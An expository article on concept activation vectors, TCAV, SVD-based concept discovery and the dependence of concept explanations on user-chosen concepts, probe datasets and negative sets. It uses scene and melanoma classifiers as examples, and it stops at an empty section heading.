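# Finding concept vectors with singular value decomposition, and the problem of user-defined concepts

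## Concept vectors, singular value decomposition and clustering

Concept-based explanations describe what a trained neural network has learned in terms that people use, such as "stripes" or "wheel". They are part of interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A standard example is an image classifier, a network that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list that includes "zebra". Even if the classifier labels zebras correctly almost every time, its developers may want to know whether it relies on the stripes or on something else, such as the grass behind the animal.

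Many explanation methods identify the pixels that matter to a classifier. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels of a single photograph to which the class score is most sensitive. It shows where the relevant region is, but not what about it matters. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much people learn from such maps. They trained classifiers on photographs with captions at the bottom, then used each network's accuracy on caption-free photographs to determine whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people then tried to determine the same thing from saliency maps. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

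Kim and colleagues proposed measuring the influence of a whole concept instead. In their method, a person chooses the concept, names it and illustrates it with example images before examining the network. This makes it a *user-defined concept*.

### Activations and latent spaces

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is the input's *activation* at that layer, also called its latent representation. A layer with d neurons produces d numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in the layer's *latent space*, a d-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

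Choosing a layer splits the network into two parts. The part up to that layer is the *feature extractor* φ, which turns an input x into its activation φ(x). The rest is the *downstream predictor* ψ, which turns the activation into class scores. The whole network is f(x) = ψ(φ(x)).

Image classifiers need one more step, because their convolutional layers produce a stack of grids, one per *channel*. Each grid records how strongly a pattern appears at each place in the image. Kim and colleagues join all the grid values into one list. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, average each grid to a single number, which leaves one axis per channel and discards the location.

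### Why directions and not single neurons

Some neurons stand for one concept, but others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. An analyst therefore can't always find a concept, such as stripes, by looking up a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite the neuron, they saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtler property uniting them.

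A concept may instead correspond to a direction in latent space, meaning a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. A *concept vector* is a direction that someone takes to represent a concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a mechanical reason to expect concepts in this form. Each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the current layer's activations, so it can pick out any one direction in a single step. A search over directions still includes single neurons, because each neuron is the direction along one axis.

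Elhage and colleagues also explain how polysemantic neurons could arise. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A layer can therefore represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, which is called *superposition*. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others seem slightly present too. Interference is a small problem if each feature occurs rarely, since rare features are seldom present together. They trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

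Researchers dispute how far this carries over to full-sized networks. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that faults in InceptionV1's architecture, not superposition, had made its late layers hard to read. With later architectural improvements and the same training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in language models add to the output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons of another language model have one dominant role, though they count some as genuinely polysemantic. These results weaken the case against interpreting single neurons in modern networks, but they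 help less with older ones. Cammarata found that the deep layers of the original InceptionV1 design are still messy after retraining, so there is reason to look at directions when explaining such a network as it stands.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

To find a direction for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a *negative set* of images to contrast them with, usually random photographs. Thirty examples of a concept were enough in some of Kim and colleagues' experiments. The feature extractor turns both sets into activations, and the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier labels an image "striped" if w · a + b > 0, where a is the image's activation and the weights w and the number b are learned in training.

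The points where w · a + b = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. For any two points a and a′ on it, subtracting one equation from the other gives w · (a − a′) = 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary. The unit vector perpendicular to the boundary that points to the striped side is the *concept activation vector* (CAV), v. These classifiers seldom separate the examples perfectly. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put their usual accuracy at 80 to 95%.

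A CAV says something about the layer and nothing yet about the zebra score, since the downstream predictor might ignore that direction. Kim and colleagues therefore measure what happens to the score when the activation of a zebra photograph moves a tiny distance ε along v. Let h be the function that gives the zebra score from the activation. The *directional derivative* is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(φ(x) + εv) − h(φ(x))] / ε = ∇h(φ(x)) · v,

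where the gradient ∇h lists how fast h changes with each neuron. If S(x) is positive, a little more of the striped direction raises the zebra score for that photograph. The *TCAV score* (from "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) > 0.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the boundary is the line 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 10, with the striped examples above it. The line's normal, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score is h = a₁a₂ − 2a₁, its gradient is (a₂ − 2, a₁).

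| Zebra photograph | Activation | Gradient | S = gradient · v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| B | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| C | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | −0.4 |
| D | (3, 2) | (0, 3) | 2.4 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs, so photograph D would contribute just as much with a value of 0.01. The gradients differ here because h is nonlinear. When the class score is a weighted sum of the activation's components, as it is after the last hidden layer of many classifiers, every input has the same gradient, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

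Any two sets of images, even random ones, yield a CAV, and a meaningless CAV can still produce a high score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, each time with a new batch of random photographs as the negative set. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, which they take to mean no relation. Nicolson and colleagues describe the test as a comparison between the scores of the concept's CAVs and those of random vectors. In one layer of the GoogLeNet classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Passing the test means that the direction is consistently related to the class score, but it is not evidence that "striped" is the right name for the direction.

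The captioned photographs also provided a check on the TCAV score. For the class "cucumber", the score of the picture concept rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions. This is good evidence that the score can track what a network relies on, although a picture and a printed word are much easier to tell apart than most concepts an analyst would want to test.

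### The singular value decomposition of an activation matrix

To compute a CAV, someone must first choose a concept. An analyst can instead start with the activations alone and look for the directions in which they are largest or vary most.

The analyst runs N inputs, the *probe dataset*, through the feature extractor and writes the activations side by side as columns. The result is the *activation matrix* Φ, with d rows (one per neuron or channel) and N columns (one per input). The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) factorises any matrix into three:

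Φ = UΣVᵀ.

- U is a d × d matrix. Its columns u₁, u₂, … are the left singular vectors. They have length one, are perpendicular to each other, and are directions in the latent space. These are the candidates for concept vectors.
- Σ is a d × N matrix with zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.
- V is an N × N matrix, again with perpendicular columns of length one. Its entries give each input's share in each direction.

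Each column of the equation expresses one activation as a sum of the same directions in different amounts: φ(xᵢ) = σ₁Vᵢ₁u₁ + σ₂Vᵢ₂u₂ + … The amount of uⱼ in an input is the dot product uⱼ · φ(xᵢ). Of all directions, u₁ has the largest total of squared amounts over the inputs, and that total is σ₁². Each later vector has the largest total among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The sign of uⱼ is arbitrary because −uⱼ gives the same total, whereas a CAV points towards its examples.

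*Principal component analysis* (PCA) subtracts the mean activation from every column, so that each row averages zero, and then applies singular value decomposition. The left singular vectors of this centred matrix are the principal directions, and σⱼ²/N is the variance of the activations along the j-th direction. Without the subtraction, σⱼ²/N is the variance along uⱼ plus the square of the mean's component in that direction.

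The difference between PCA and the SVD of uncentred activations can be large in neural networks, because many layers output only zero or positive numbers and the mean then lies far from the origin. Take two inputs with activations (10, 4) and (10, 6). They differ only in the second neuron, and PCA gives (0, 1) as the first direction. The SVD of the uncentred matrix gives about (0.89, 0.45), which is almost exactly the direction of the mean, (10, 5). Its second vector must be perpendicular to the first, at about (−0.45, 0.89), so neither vector is the axis along which the inputs differ. Graziani and colleagues describe their singular vectors as aligned with variance, but they apply the SVD to the activation matrix without centring it. Their leading direction may therefore partly reflect what all the images have in common.

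The SVD returns at most d directions, all perpendicular to each other, but a layer in superposition represents more than d features, and their directions are not all perpendicular. A singular vector may therefore lie between several features and respond to all of them. For this reason, Graziani and colleagues follow the SVD with clustering.

### k-means and hierarchical clustering

Clustering groups nearby points without using labels. In *k-means*, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Different starting positions can lead to different groups. For four points at 1, 2, 6 and 7 on a line, k = 2 gives the natural pairs, with centres at 1.5 and 6.5. With k = 3, the algorithm splits one of these pairs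 to make a third group, even though its two points are close together. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applies k-means to the activations of pieces of images and discards pieces far from their centre.

*Hierarchical clustering* usually starts with every point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, building a tree. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between groups, for instance as the gap between their nearest members, and a threshold beyond which merging stops. With the same four points, the pairs form at distance 1 and would join each other at distance 4. A threshold of 3 therefore leaves two groups, a threshold of 5 leaves one, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves all four points separate. The number of groups depends on both the data and the analyst's choice of threshold. Graziani and colleagues use such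 a threshold to find the number of groups, run k-means with that number, and take the mean activation of each final group as a candidate concept vector.

### Naming first or finding first

One of the two ways to find a concept vector is to name the concept first and then find its direction, as with a CAV. The resulting vector has a clear label, but analysts can only find vectors for concepts they thought to test. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may choose the wrong ones. Graziani and colleagues add that concepts may be hard to define in fields such as biology and chemistry.

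In the other approach, *concept discovery*, researchers find the directions first, by SVD, clustering or both, and name them afterwards. This requires no concept labels at the start. Each direction is a list of d numbers, so someone still has to look at the inputs that lie furthest along it and decide what, if anything, they have in common.

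## A scene classifier explained with two sets of labelled concepts

User-defined concepts limit an explanation to what the analyst thought to test. Graziani and colleagues call this *experimenter bias*, a term from psychology. In AIhub's *Exploring layers in deep learning models* (2023), an interview about this work, Graziani adds that people frame their questions around what they already know and expect, and so overlook other variables that may matter.

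### The rat experiment behind the charge

Graziani cites Rosenthal and Fode's *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat* (1963) for the term. Rosenthal and Jacobson describe such an experiment in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (1968). Twelve psychology students each received five laboratory rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. The experimenters told six students that their rats came from a line bred to run mazes well, and told the other six that their rats would be poor at it for genetic reasons. The rats said to be good at mazes did better from the start, while those said to be poor at them sometimes refused to leave the starting position.

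Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, reports this pattern in two rat studies, with p-values of .01 and .02. He tentatively suggests handling as the cause, because the students who believed their rats were bright reported handling them more often and more gently. Cheating doesn't seem to explain the effect, since most of the cheating he detected worked against it.

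The students' expectations changed a measurement, but an analyst who computes a TCAV score works with a fixed network, so a photograph produces the same activation whatever the analyst hopes to find. With TCAV, a concept that nobody tests is never measured. Rosenthal recommends automating experiments where possible, or keeping the people who collect the data from learning the hypothesis. Neither remedy addresses untested concepts, because computing a CAV is already automatic, and an analyst who did not know the hypothesis would still need a list of concepts.

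The comparison holds in part. Rosenthal notes that a researcher's choice of variables is a clue to what the researcher expects, and the same is true of a list of concepts. Expectations can also affect the measurement, because the analyst picks the example images for each concept and the negative set, and both affect the CAV. But the main complaint against user-defined concepts is that users may leave some out, and the rat experiment did not study omission.

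### One classifier, two probe datasets

Researchers can measure how much an explanation depends on the concepts and images they supply by explaining the same network with two different datasets. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "cornfield". The classifier is a ResNet18, a common type of convolutional network with 18 layers, trained on the Places365 photograph collection. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). People have labelled the objects and their parts in both datasets, so choosing a dataset also means choosing the list of concepts and the examples of each.

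For each scene class, the first step was to fit a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's answer from the concept labels alone. Its inputs record whether each concept is present in the image, and a penalty keeps the number of concepts small. The concepts with the largest weights are the explanation. For hockey arenas, these were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For cornfields, they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

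The link between cornfields and dogs in the Pascal explanation is more likely to come from the dataset than from the classifier, since dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Someone who saw only that explanation might suspect the classifier. Pascal's bedroom photographs also tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the original answers. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Because this layer could use everything in the network's activations, they treat these figures as upper bounds for any explanation built from the respective dataset's labelled concepts.

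The labels of single neurons changed as well. NetDissect gives a neuron the label whose human-marked regions overlap most with the image regions where the neuron is most active. The overlap score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, and a score above 0.04 counts as a match. Of 123 neurons that matched a label in both datasets, 60 had very different labels according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

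Polysemantic neurons could produce such a result, because each dataset might reveal a different concept that a neuron responds to. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored both labels of each neuron on both datasets, and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both concepts. This test is weakened by the datasets using different names for some concepts. Nine of the 69 neurons have the label "bus" with Pascal, and all nine score zero for "bus" on ADE20k, which labels buses "autobus". Some of these neurons may therefore respond to buses in both datasets and also to something else.

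For the CAVs, they took 32 concepts that each occur in over 1% of the images and trained one vector for each concept on each dataset. They compared the two vectors for each concept by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The paper's text gives an average of 0.078, but a table gives a mean of 0.087. The text probably reports the median, because the 32 values in the appendix have a median of 0.078 and a mean of about 0.087. By either figure, the two vectors for a concept are typically close to perpendicular. The similarity for "chair" is only 0.034, although each vector separates images with chairs from images without them quite well.

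A low similarity doesn't prove that an analyst would reach different conclusions, since two very different directions can sort the same images equally well. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores. Piratla, Heo and colleagues compared the resulting explanations in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (2023), using the same kind of scene classifier and the same two datasets. They ranked 730 concepts by importance for each of 50 scenes, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1. With TCAV, an important concept's rank differed by 0.41 on average between the two datasets. The difference was just as large with a regression on human concept labels, so errors in recognising the concepts cannot be the only cause.

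Piratla and colleagues reduced the shift to 0.19 with a method that estimates how uncertain each concept's importance is and shrinks the uncertain values towards zero. The shift is smaller partly because the method gives almost no importance to concepts that are rare in the probe dataset. This caution is sensible, but those concepts may still matter to the classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but concede that few datasets have concept labels.

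### Concepts that are harder to learn than the scenes

Explaining the prediction "bathroom" by a toilet and a bathtub suggests that the network recognises those objects and uses them to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by measuring how hard each concept is to learn. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on activations from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ranked the images by the classifier's output and computed the *average precision*, which is high when the images that contain the concept come first. Rare concepts tend to score lower, so the researchers normalised all scores to a base rate of 1 in 365.

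The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider for a dataset of bird photographs, where the concepts scored 2.3% and the species 65.9%. Explanations might still rely on the easier concepts, so Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten scene classes. They identified these concepts with a method that splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept vectors. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

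A network that can barely detect screen doors probably doesn't use them to recognise bathrooms. Screen doors may be in the explanation only because they occur together with bathrooms in the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a correct explanation can use only concepts that are easy to learn.

Their evidence does not prove this, because weak cues can add up. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore rely on five concepts that are all harder to detect than the class. The comparison also favours the classes. Training on Places365 adapted every layer of the classifier to recognising scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of a finished network, sometimes trained on little more than ten positive examples. Using activations from a network trained on Places365 made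 no significant difference, which answers part of this objection. The test can give good reason to doubt an explanation, but it can't show that the network ignores a concept.

### How many concepts people can use

An analyst could leave out fewer concepts by using a longer list, but people have to read the explanations. NetDissect, for instance, uses all 1,197 concepts in Broden, which includes ADE20k and Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and gave each one type of explanation. Participants in the concept groups ticked the concepts they saw in each image. The web page used the ticks to compute a score for each of four scene classes, and participants chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

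| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in an image that participants ticked (recall). For the concept groups, accuracy is how often the ticks gave the highest score to the class the classifier predicted. The researchers used only images for which perfect ticking would lead to the right class, so every error comes from people misjudging which concepts were present.

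Recall fell as the list grew, but accuracy hardly changed. The best concept group scored about five percentage points higher than the group that saw example images. With 25 people in each group and standard deviations of 24 and 30 points, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Participants also saw how well explanations of different lengths matched the classifier's predictions, and chose the length they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore propose an upper limit of 32. This limit mainly reflects preference, because no participant attempted the recognition task with more than 32 concepts. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

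Long lists can cause statistical errors too. Piratla and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear case where only one concept on the list matters, the probability that an ordinary regression ranks it first falls exponentially as the list grows. Their own method was more robust in a test on a classifier of cars and planes, where it still ranked the true concepts highly after they added 50 irrelevant animal concepts to the list.

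### Correlated concepts

Some concepts occur together so often that it is hard to find a separate direction for each. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, give the example of "beard" and "necktie" in a collection of celebrity photographs. Both are common in pictures of men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. To separate such vectors, they train all the CAVs together and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

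L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Each row of C is one CAV, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With vectors of length one, CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair, so the penalty is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. The number α sets the penalty's weight. If α is very large, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer represent their concepts. In the experiments, the CAVs became almost perpendicular and separated the images nearly as well as before. The method assumes that different concepts should have perpendicular directions, which may be wrong for a layer in superposition. It also can't separate a listed concept from an unlisted one.

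In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) address a different problem, in which something about the image distorts the concept labels. For example, reflections in a photograph may lead an annotator to mark a bird's back as green. Bahadori and Heckerman work mainly with *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts from the image and then predict the class from those concepts.

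Let y be the class, d the concept as it really relates to the class, and c the annotator's label. A hidden factor u, such as the lighting, affects both the image and the label. Bahadori and Heckerman assume that

d = f(y) + ε and c = d + h(u),

where ε is noise and both ε and u are independent of the class. The average label within a class is then E[c | y] = f(y) + a constant, because the lighting has the same average effect on every class. They replace each image's concept label with the average for its class, train a network to predict these averages from the images, and use the predictions to predict the class. Statisticians call this approach *instrumental variables*. The class is the instrument, meaning a quantity that is related to the concept but not to the hidden factor.

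The method was tested on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In one photograph, an annotator had marked a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green, a value of 1.0. The average for the species is 0.12, and the method predicted 0.11. The correct species was among the model's top five predictions for 49.3% of images, up from 39.5%.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The network learned to predict class averages, so its predictions should lie near them. The averages also depend only on the class, which makes the class easier to recover. A test on synthetic data is more convincing, because the true concepts were known. The method came closer to the truth in that test than ordinary training, whose error did not disappear with more data.

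The synthetic data satisfied the assumption that the hidden factor is independent of the class, but real photographs may not. If photographers usually find cormorants near green water, the water is related to the species, and averaging within the species doesn't remove its effect. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest applying the same correction to the concept labels used for TCAV, but they report no test of this.

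Correlations in the probe dataset can also make a network appear to use a concept that it has never encountered. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ICON decomposition* with a classifier of skin lesions. They added a synthetic microscope lens, an artefact absent from the classifier's training data, to test images and made it increasingly correlated with melanoma. When they measured the lens's importance with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a concept from the activations, its share of the total importance rose to as much as 12%. Two kinds of CAV score also stayed high, although the network could not have learned to rely on the lens.

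Their own method, ICON, gave the lens a share of less than 1%. ICON divides the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts and the class labels, and assigns any variance that several of them could explain to the strongest contributor. In networks that had learned to use the lens as a shortcut, the lens's share rose with the strength of the shortcut, up to 43%. The allocation rule keeps out concepts that are only correlated with an important one, but it could also hide a weaker concept that the network uses.

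### Missing concepts

If the concept that matters is missing from the list, the explanation may credit others in its place. Piratla and colleagues analyse a case in which the class score depends only on one direction, u, and the list contains two concepts that are almost unrelated to it. Suppose their vectors are

c₁ = 0.02u + 0.98v and c₂ = 0.01u + 0.99v,

where v is perpendicular to u. A regression can still reproduce u exactly, as 99c₁ − 98c₂. Both concepts get enormous weights, although neither has much to do with the class. This affects explanations that combine concepts in a weighted sum. TCAV avoids it by testing each concept separately, but gives no sign that anything is missing.

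ICON reports the share of the variance that none of the listed concepts explains. A large share may mean that the list is incomplete, or that the network represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture. It doesn't identify the missing concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) recommends a similar check for concept bottleneck models. If even a very complex model can't predict the class accurately from the concepts, the list is probably incomplete. The paper also notes that researchers still lack a general framework for interpreting unknown concepts and adding them safely.

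Methods that describe a network in words have this problem too. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) presents a method that selects descriptions from a prepared list, so a concept missing from the list cannot appear in the explanation. If all the descriptions match poorly, the list may need more entries.

Concept discovery can sometimes find concepts that a user's list leaves out. The experiments in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) include a bird classifier that had learned to rely on the background. The researchers split its activations into directions without using concept labels, and consistently found one that responded mainly to backgrounds. The method worked best with at least ten directions. To identify this direction, they used masks that separate each bird from its surroundings, so they already knew which fault to look for.

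### The case for choosing concepts

People often examine a network because they worry that it relies on a particular concept. Rane and colleagues mention skin-cancer classifiers that rely on skin markings or plasters, and brain-disease classifiers that rely on a patient's sex or recruitment site. An auditor needs to know whether the network uses that specific concept. If a discovery method returns no direction for sex, the network may still rely on it.

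Choosing the concept first also lets the auditor state a hypothesis that the result can contradict. Rane and colleagues tested 30 concepts chosen in advance on a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, and identified sex as a shortcut. People usually decide what a discovered direction means after seeing the images, so those images can't independently test the description.

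Analysts can extend this approach to thousands of concepts if they don't need example images for each one. Piratla and colleagues used CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a shared latent space, to specify concepts in words. They took 2,020 words from notes by annotators who had examined ImageNet for irrelevant features, such as doors in pictures of doormats. They then explained an ImageNet classifier's predictions for 40 classes that each had a known irrelevant feature. That feature was among the ten most important concepts for 25 classes and among the top 50 for 36. This result is useful to an auditor checking for many known faults at once. It is weaker evidence about unknown faults, because the annotators had already described these ones in their notes.

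## A melanoma classifier and the choice of contrast images

Even with a sensible concept and good examples of it, an analyst still has to choose a negative set. A CAV points from the negative set towards the examples, so its meaning depends on both. Nicolson and colleagues show the consequences with a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of lesions.

### Two negative sets for the same medical concepts

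In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023), Yan and colleagues computed CAVs in one layer of a skin-cancer classifier. They did not make clear which negative sets they used, and their dataset is not public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the ISIC 2019 collection of skin images. The classifier has an area under the curve of 0.91, meaning it scores a random melanoma above a random other lesion 91% of the time.

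The concepts came from another dataset, derm7pt, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. A feature such as streaks or vascular structures (visible blood vessels) is either regular, irregular or absent, and the irregular forms should count towards melanoma. The researchers themselves labelled three possible *confounders*, which give no information about the lesion but might still influence the network: rulers, dark corners left by a round lens opening, and dark borders. They used 70 example images per concept and trained 30 CAVs for each concept with different random images in the negative set.

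With random images as the negative set, the CAVs for the medical concepts were right only 50 to 65% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then used images labelled "absent", so the CAV for irregular streaks, for example, had to separate lesions with irregular streaks from lesions without streaks. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. The CAVs for the confounders reached 80 to 90%, probably because the confounders are visually simpler.

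The TCAV scores looked convincing with either negative set. The irregular forms had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the medical scores were consistent across layers. The confounders often had no significant effect. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the network classifies lesions much as an expert does.

The similarities between the CAVs undermine that conclusion. Regular and irregular vessels are opposites, so their CAVs should point in different directions. But with "absent" images as the negative set, the CAVs for opposite concepts were often each other's nearest neighbours. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared when random images were the negative set.

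### Why a shared negative set can bring opposites together

The simplest way to compute a CAV is to subtract the mean activation of the negative set from the mean activation of the concept's examples. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common type of linear classifier gives almost the same direction when its weights are strongly penalised and the two sets are the same size. The paper calls the usual choice of negative images "rather arbitrary", although their mean is one of the two terms in the subtraction.

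If two concepts have the same negative set, both CAVs are computed by subtracting the same mean. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one measuring how many vessels are visible and the other how irregular they are. Lesions with regular vessels have a mean activation of (2, −1), those with irregular vessels (2, 1), and those without vessels (0, 0). In the random images, half the lesions have no vessels, a quarter have regular vessels and a quarter have irregular ones, so the mean is (1, 0).

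| Negative set | CAV for "regular" | CAV for "irregular" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions without vessels | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | 0.6 |
| Random lesions | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| The opposite kind of vessel | (0, −2) | (0, 2) | −1 |

Every row uses the same network and the same examples of the concept. When the negative set is vessel-free lesions, both CAVs mostly represent whether vessels are visible. Each clinical feature has its own "absent" images, so this effect makes the CAVs for two forms of the same feature more similar, but not the CAVs for different features, such as irregular streaks and irregular vessels.

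Using the same negative images for both CAVs can make them more similar by chance, because any peculiarity of that sample affects both vectors. In the extreme case, the two positive sets and the shared negative set are random draws of equal size from one collection. The two CAVs then represent no concept, but in a layer with many neurons their cosine similarity is still about 0.5.

Nicolson and colleagues hypothesize that the shared negative set explains the pattern. The pattern disappears with random images, which supports the hypothesis, but they did not test how much of the pattern is due to the content of the "absent" images and how much to their reuse. Giving each of the two opposite concepts its own half of the "absent" images would separate the two effects.

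The researchers decline to interpret either set of medical scores. The CAVs trained against random images hardly separate their concepts, and those trained against "absent" images don't seem to represent the concepts they are labeled with. A high score for "irregular vascular structures" might only mean that vessels of any kind raise the melanoma score. This caution is justified because the main reason to believe the scores was that they were plausible.

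Another option is to contrast irregular vessels with regular ones. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of contrast for conceptors, which represent a concept by a graded collection of directions instead of a single vector. When they amplified a concept inside a network, conceptors fitted to opposing values strengthened the evidence for both opposites more consistently than conceptors fitted to presence and absence. However, a contrast between opposites can show only whether irregularity matters to the network, not whether the presence of vessels does.

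The significance test also requires contrast images, because it compares a concept's scores with those of random CAVs. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, trained their random CAVs on 2,870 skin images with randomly assigned labels. They left out all melanomas and ordinary moles, reasoning that the remaining images would hardly contain the concepts being tested. This gives a cleaner baseline, but one drawn from different kinds of lesions than the concepts are.

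### Entanglement in images with known answers

Nobody knows for certain which features the melanoma network uses. To study CAVs in a setting where this is clearer, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple images that each contain four objects. Every object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and a network trained on the images must recognise classes such as "striped triangles". The researchers can control which properties occur together.

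They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions. In the first, all combinations were equally likely, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours, and the similarity became slightly positive. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle, and the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for one concept. The researchers call a CAV *entangled* if it also responds to a concept other than the one it is labelled with.

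This affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it did not need red. The researchers conclude that it probably did not use red at all, which goes a little further than the evidence. Every red object in this version is a triangle, so the network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognise a blue one.

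The CAVs for different colours had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue". Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned that an object has only one colour. The contrast images could produce the same result without this learning. Suppose three neurons count red, green and blue objects. The images for "red" contain four red objects, with activation (4, 0, 0), while random images average (4/3, 4/3, 4/3). Subtracting this average gives a CAV for "red" along (2, −1, −1), and the CAV for "green" points along (−1, 2, −1). Their cosine similarity is −0.5, even though the network stores the colours on perpendicular axes. With six colours, the same calculation gives −0.2. The researchers did find weaker negative similarities in the version of Elements with six colours.

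### Where the concept appears in the image

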